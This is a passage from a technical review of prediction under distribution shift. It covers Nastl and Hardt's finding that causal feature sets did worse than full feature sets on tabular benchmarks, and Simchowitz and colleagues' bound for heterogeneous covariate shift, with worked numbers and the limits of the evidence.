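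When applied to the new group, the causal models lost significantly more accuracy than the full models in seven tasks. They lost less in only one, predicting death in intensive care, where the causal model predicted the majority outcome and so had little accuracy to lose.

The size of the advantage varied widely between tasks. For diabetes, all the feature sets gave accuracies of about 87% to 88% in the training groups and 82% to 84% in the held-out one. Most people don't have diabetes, so always predicting no diabetes was almost as accurate as the best model, and the task was a poor way to compare feature sets. For income, accuracies differed by more than 10 points. The overall finding also held for balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight.

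Adding anti-causal features, which are effects of the label, to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new group in all five tasks that had them. Alone, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant in the training groups, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new group. Nastl and Hardt could run special methods for learning invariant relations on eight tasks, and these methods never did better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

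This is strong evidence against discarding features by default, but weaker evidence about partitions, because Nastl and Hardt chose features by their relation to the label, not by whether they shift. Subcovariate shift gives no reason to drop features. Neither this study nor Liu and colleagues' compared weights on a few declared features with weights on all features.

### Why causal features may have done worse

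If all the causes of the label are recorded and its mechanism never changes, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk over arbitrarily large changes to the features than one that uses only those causal features. This guarantee doesn't cover average risk. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the guarantee, but they argue that real tabular data seldom meet its assumptions. Their simulations confirmed that causal features do best only after a strong shift. The surgery estimator similarly gives up some accuracy under a familiar policy for stability under an unfamiliar one.

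The shifts in the benchmarks may also be too mild, or of the wrong kind. Zuo and Wang cite an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts preserve the unstable correlations that ordinary training exploits. Such benchmarks can't show what happens when those correlations break. Nastl and Hardt respond that advocates of causal methods should supply real benchmarks on which the methods succeed.

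Nastl and Hardt describe two candidates. One is the pneumonia case, in which intensive care made asthmatic patients look safe. The other comes from a study by Nestor and colleagues (2019), who trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and models trained on the raw measurements suddenly did much worse. Models that used groups of measurements defined by clinical experts continued to perform surprisingly well. The experts had grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity, so a change in how staff recorded it mattered less. In this real change over time, human knowledge about the features helped without removing any information about the patient's health.

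The sorting of features into causal and non-causal may also be wrong. Nastl and Hardt checked for this by removing causal features one at a time, adding other features one at a time to the arguably causal set, and trying 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these feature sets beat the full set. The exception was a task about whether students solve problems in an online learning tool, where models did better in new schools without the feature that records the skill being tested. That skill almost certainly affects whether a student solves the problem, so the exception does not favour causal features either.

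These checks can't restore a cause that nobody recorded. Two later papers accept the finding and attribute it to such missing causes. Reddy and colleagues point to hidden confounding, and Zuo and Wang to non-causal features that stand in for the missing causes. In Zuo and Wang's example from the previous section, the unrecorded cause is the severity of the illness. If average severity rises by two standard deviations, the squared error of the model with only the recorded cause increases from 2 to 6, while that of the model that also uses the laboratory reading increases from 1.5 to 2.5. This shift makes the non-causal laboratory reading more useful, whereas a noisier instrument makes it less useful.

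Nastl and Hardt also offer a simpler explanation. If two populations differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best classifier for one is also the best for the other. A flexible model trained on plenty of data with all the features comes close to that classifier, so removing features can only move the model further from it. But this explanation assumes covariate shift, which Liu and colleagues found describes most large drops in performance poorly.

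The causal relations themselves may also vary. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less in California. In that case, even a complete and correct list of causes would not give a stable predictor.

### When ordinary training withstands a shift

Ordinary training may protect against some shifts by itself. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) study this in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, where one block of features shifts much more than another. They assume covariate shift and an additive relation,

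$$E[Y\mid Z,W]=g^*(Z)+h^*(W),$$

and fit a model $g(Z)+h(W)$ by ordinary least squares. The functions that $g$ can take belong to a simple class, such as straight lines, while $h$ comes from a richer one. No one has to declare which block will shift.

Let $\nu_{ZW}$ be the largest density ratio between target and source for the full set of features, and $\nu_W$ the largest ratio for $W$ alone. The standard argument multiplies the model's entire excess error in the source by $\nu_{ZW}$. Simchowitz and colleagues split that error into two parts. If age and blood pressure are correlated, the fit can credit blood pressure with some of the effect of age. Let

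$$c(w)=E_P\big[g(Z)-g^*(Z)\mid W=w\big]$$

be the part of the mistake in $g$ that can be predicted from $W$. The function $h$ can compensate for it. Then

$$E_Q\big[(g+h-g^*-h^*)^2\big]\le 2\,\nu_{ZW}\,E_P\big[(g-g^*-c)^2\big]+2\,\nu_W\,E_P\big[(h-h^*+c)^2\big].$$

The second part of the error depends only on $W$, so a change in the age mix can increase it only as far as it changes the overall distribution of blood pressure. The full shift can increase the first part, but that part is small when $g$ is simple, because a simple function takes little data to fit.

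The paper's main result is that the slow learning of $h$ has little effect on how well $g$ is learned. If $r_g$ and $r_h$ are the rates at which the errors of the two classes shrink, then $r_h$ enters the first part only as roughly its square. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, with $r_g=0.0005$, $r_h=0.01$ and a noise variance of 1, and that some ages are 30 times as common in the target as in the source but no blood pressure is more than 1.5 times as common. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the standard bound is 0.32 and the new one is 0.04.

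If the complicated block is the one that shifts, $\nu_W$ is about as large as $\nu_{ZW}$ and the advantage disappears. The result also fits reading (B) best, where $\nu_W$ is exactly 1. Under subcovariate shift, $\nu_W$ can exceed 1 because a change in the age mix also changes how common high blood pressure is.

When $g$ is linear, we can replace the density ratio with a much milder measure, which is how much more $Z$ varies around its prediction from $W$ in the target than in the source. In the earlier Gaussian example, the standard deviation was 1 in the source and 10 in the target, and the importance weights had no upper bound. If $Z$ has the same mean in both and is unrelated to $W$, the error in a linear $g$ grows at most a hundredfold.

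The theorem needs several further conditions:

- The true functions belong to the classes used for fitting, and all functions in those classes are bounded.
- The class for $h$ is rich enough to absorb the correction $c$. This holds, for example, if the blocks are independent and $h$ can include any constant, or if everything is linear and the features are jointly Gaussian.
- There are no interactions between the blocks. The running example breaks this condition, because high blood pressure adds 20 percentage points to the risk of younger patients and 40 to that of older ones.

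Simchowitz and colleagues ran some experiments that met these conditions and some that did not. They called one feature simpler than another if, without any shift, a network made smaller errors on a prediction task involving the first than on a comparable task involving the second.

| Task | Simpler feature | More complex feature |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression | Block with fewer dimensions or a smaller network | The other block |
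| Land birds and water birds in photographs | Background | Type of bird |
| Combining two attributes of celebrity faces | Baldness | Big lips |
| Robot arm pushing an object | Mass of the object | Damping of the joints |

In every case, performance fell less when the simpler feature shifted. The simulated regression matches the theory most closely, but its two blocks were independent, so it doesn't test the difficult part of the proof, which concerns correlated features. In the bird photographs, the complex feature is also the label, so changing how often it occurs is a label shift, not a covariate shift. The sizes of changes in mass and damping are also hard to compare. The experiments support the general pattern, but the researchers created all the shifts themselves.

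Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this effect may help explain why ordinary training is so hard to outperform. If so, a hospital has more reason to worry about a shift in, say, the content of medical images than about an equally large shift in patients' age, whose effect is often simple.

### What comparisons between real places leave open

Causal features won in none of the 16 tasks, but 16 is a small sample. Even if the tasks were an independent random sample, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with causal features winning in up to 17% of similar tasks. The tasks aren't independent, since four use the same census survey. Each task also has only one held-out group.

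Nobody knows the true partition in these data, except for the constructed age shift. When accuracy drops between Nebraska and Louisiana, an analyst can estimate how much of the drop comes from changed risks, but no record shows which mechanisms changed. A method that does badly there may have had the wrong partition, too little data or no good partition to find, as with the bicycle rentals.

Some of the splits also cannot be used to test reweighting, which needs the training and test data to overlap on the feature being reweighted. When a model is trained on people of normal weight and tested on people who are overweight, the two sets share no weight category.

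Average results are a poor guide to performance under rare, large shifts. Suppose a company sells Zuo and Wang's two models to 20 hospitals, and one hospital has an instrument that adds noise with a variance of 8 to the laboratory reading. The model that uses the reading has an error of 1.5 at 19 hospitals and 3.5 at the last, while the model that ignores it has an error of 2 everywhere. The first model has the lower average error, 1.6 against 2. A study that missed the last hospital would find the first model better at every hospital it included.

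Existing datasets are likely to miss such hospitals. National surveys use largely the same questions across states, and researchers who combine records from several sources usually choose ones that are easy to compare. Both practices filter out changes in how people measure and record things, which are among the changes an expert would be most likely to know about.
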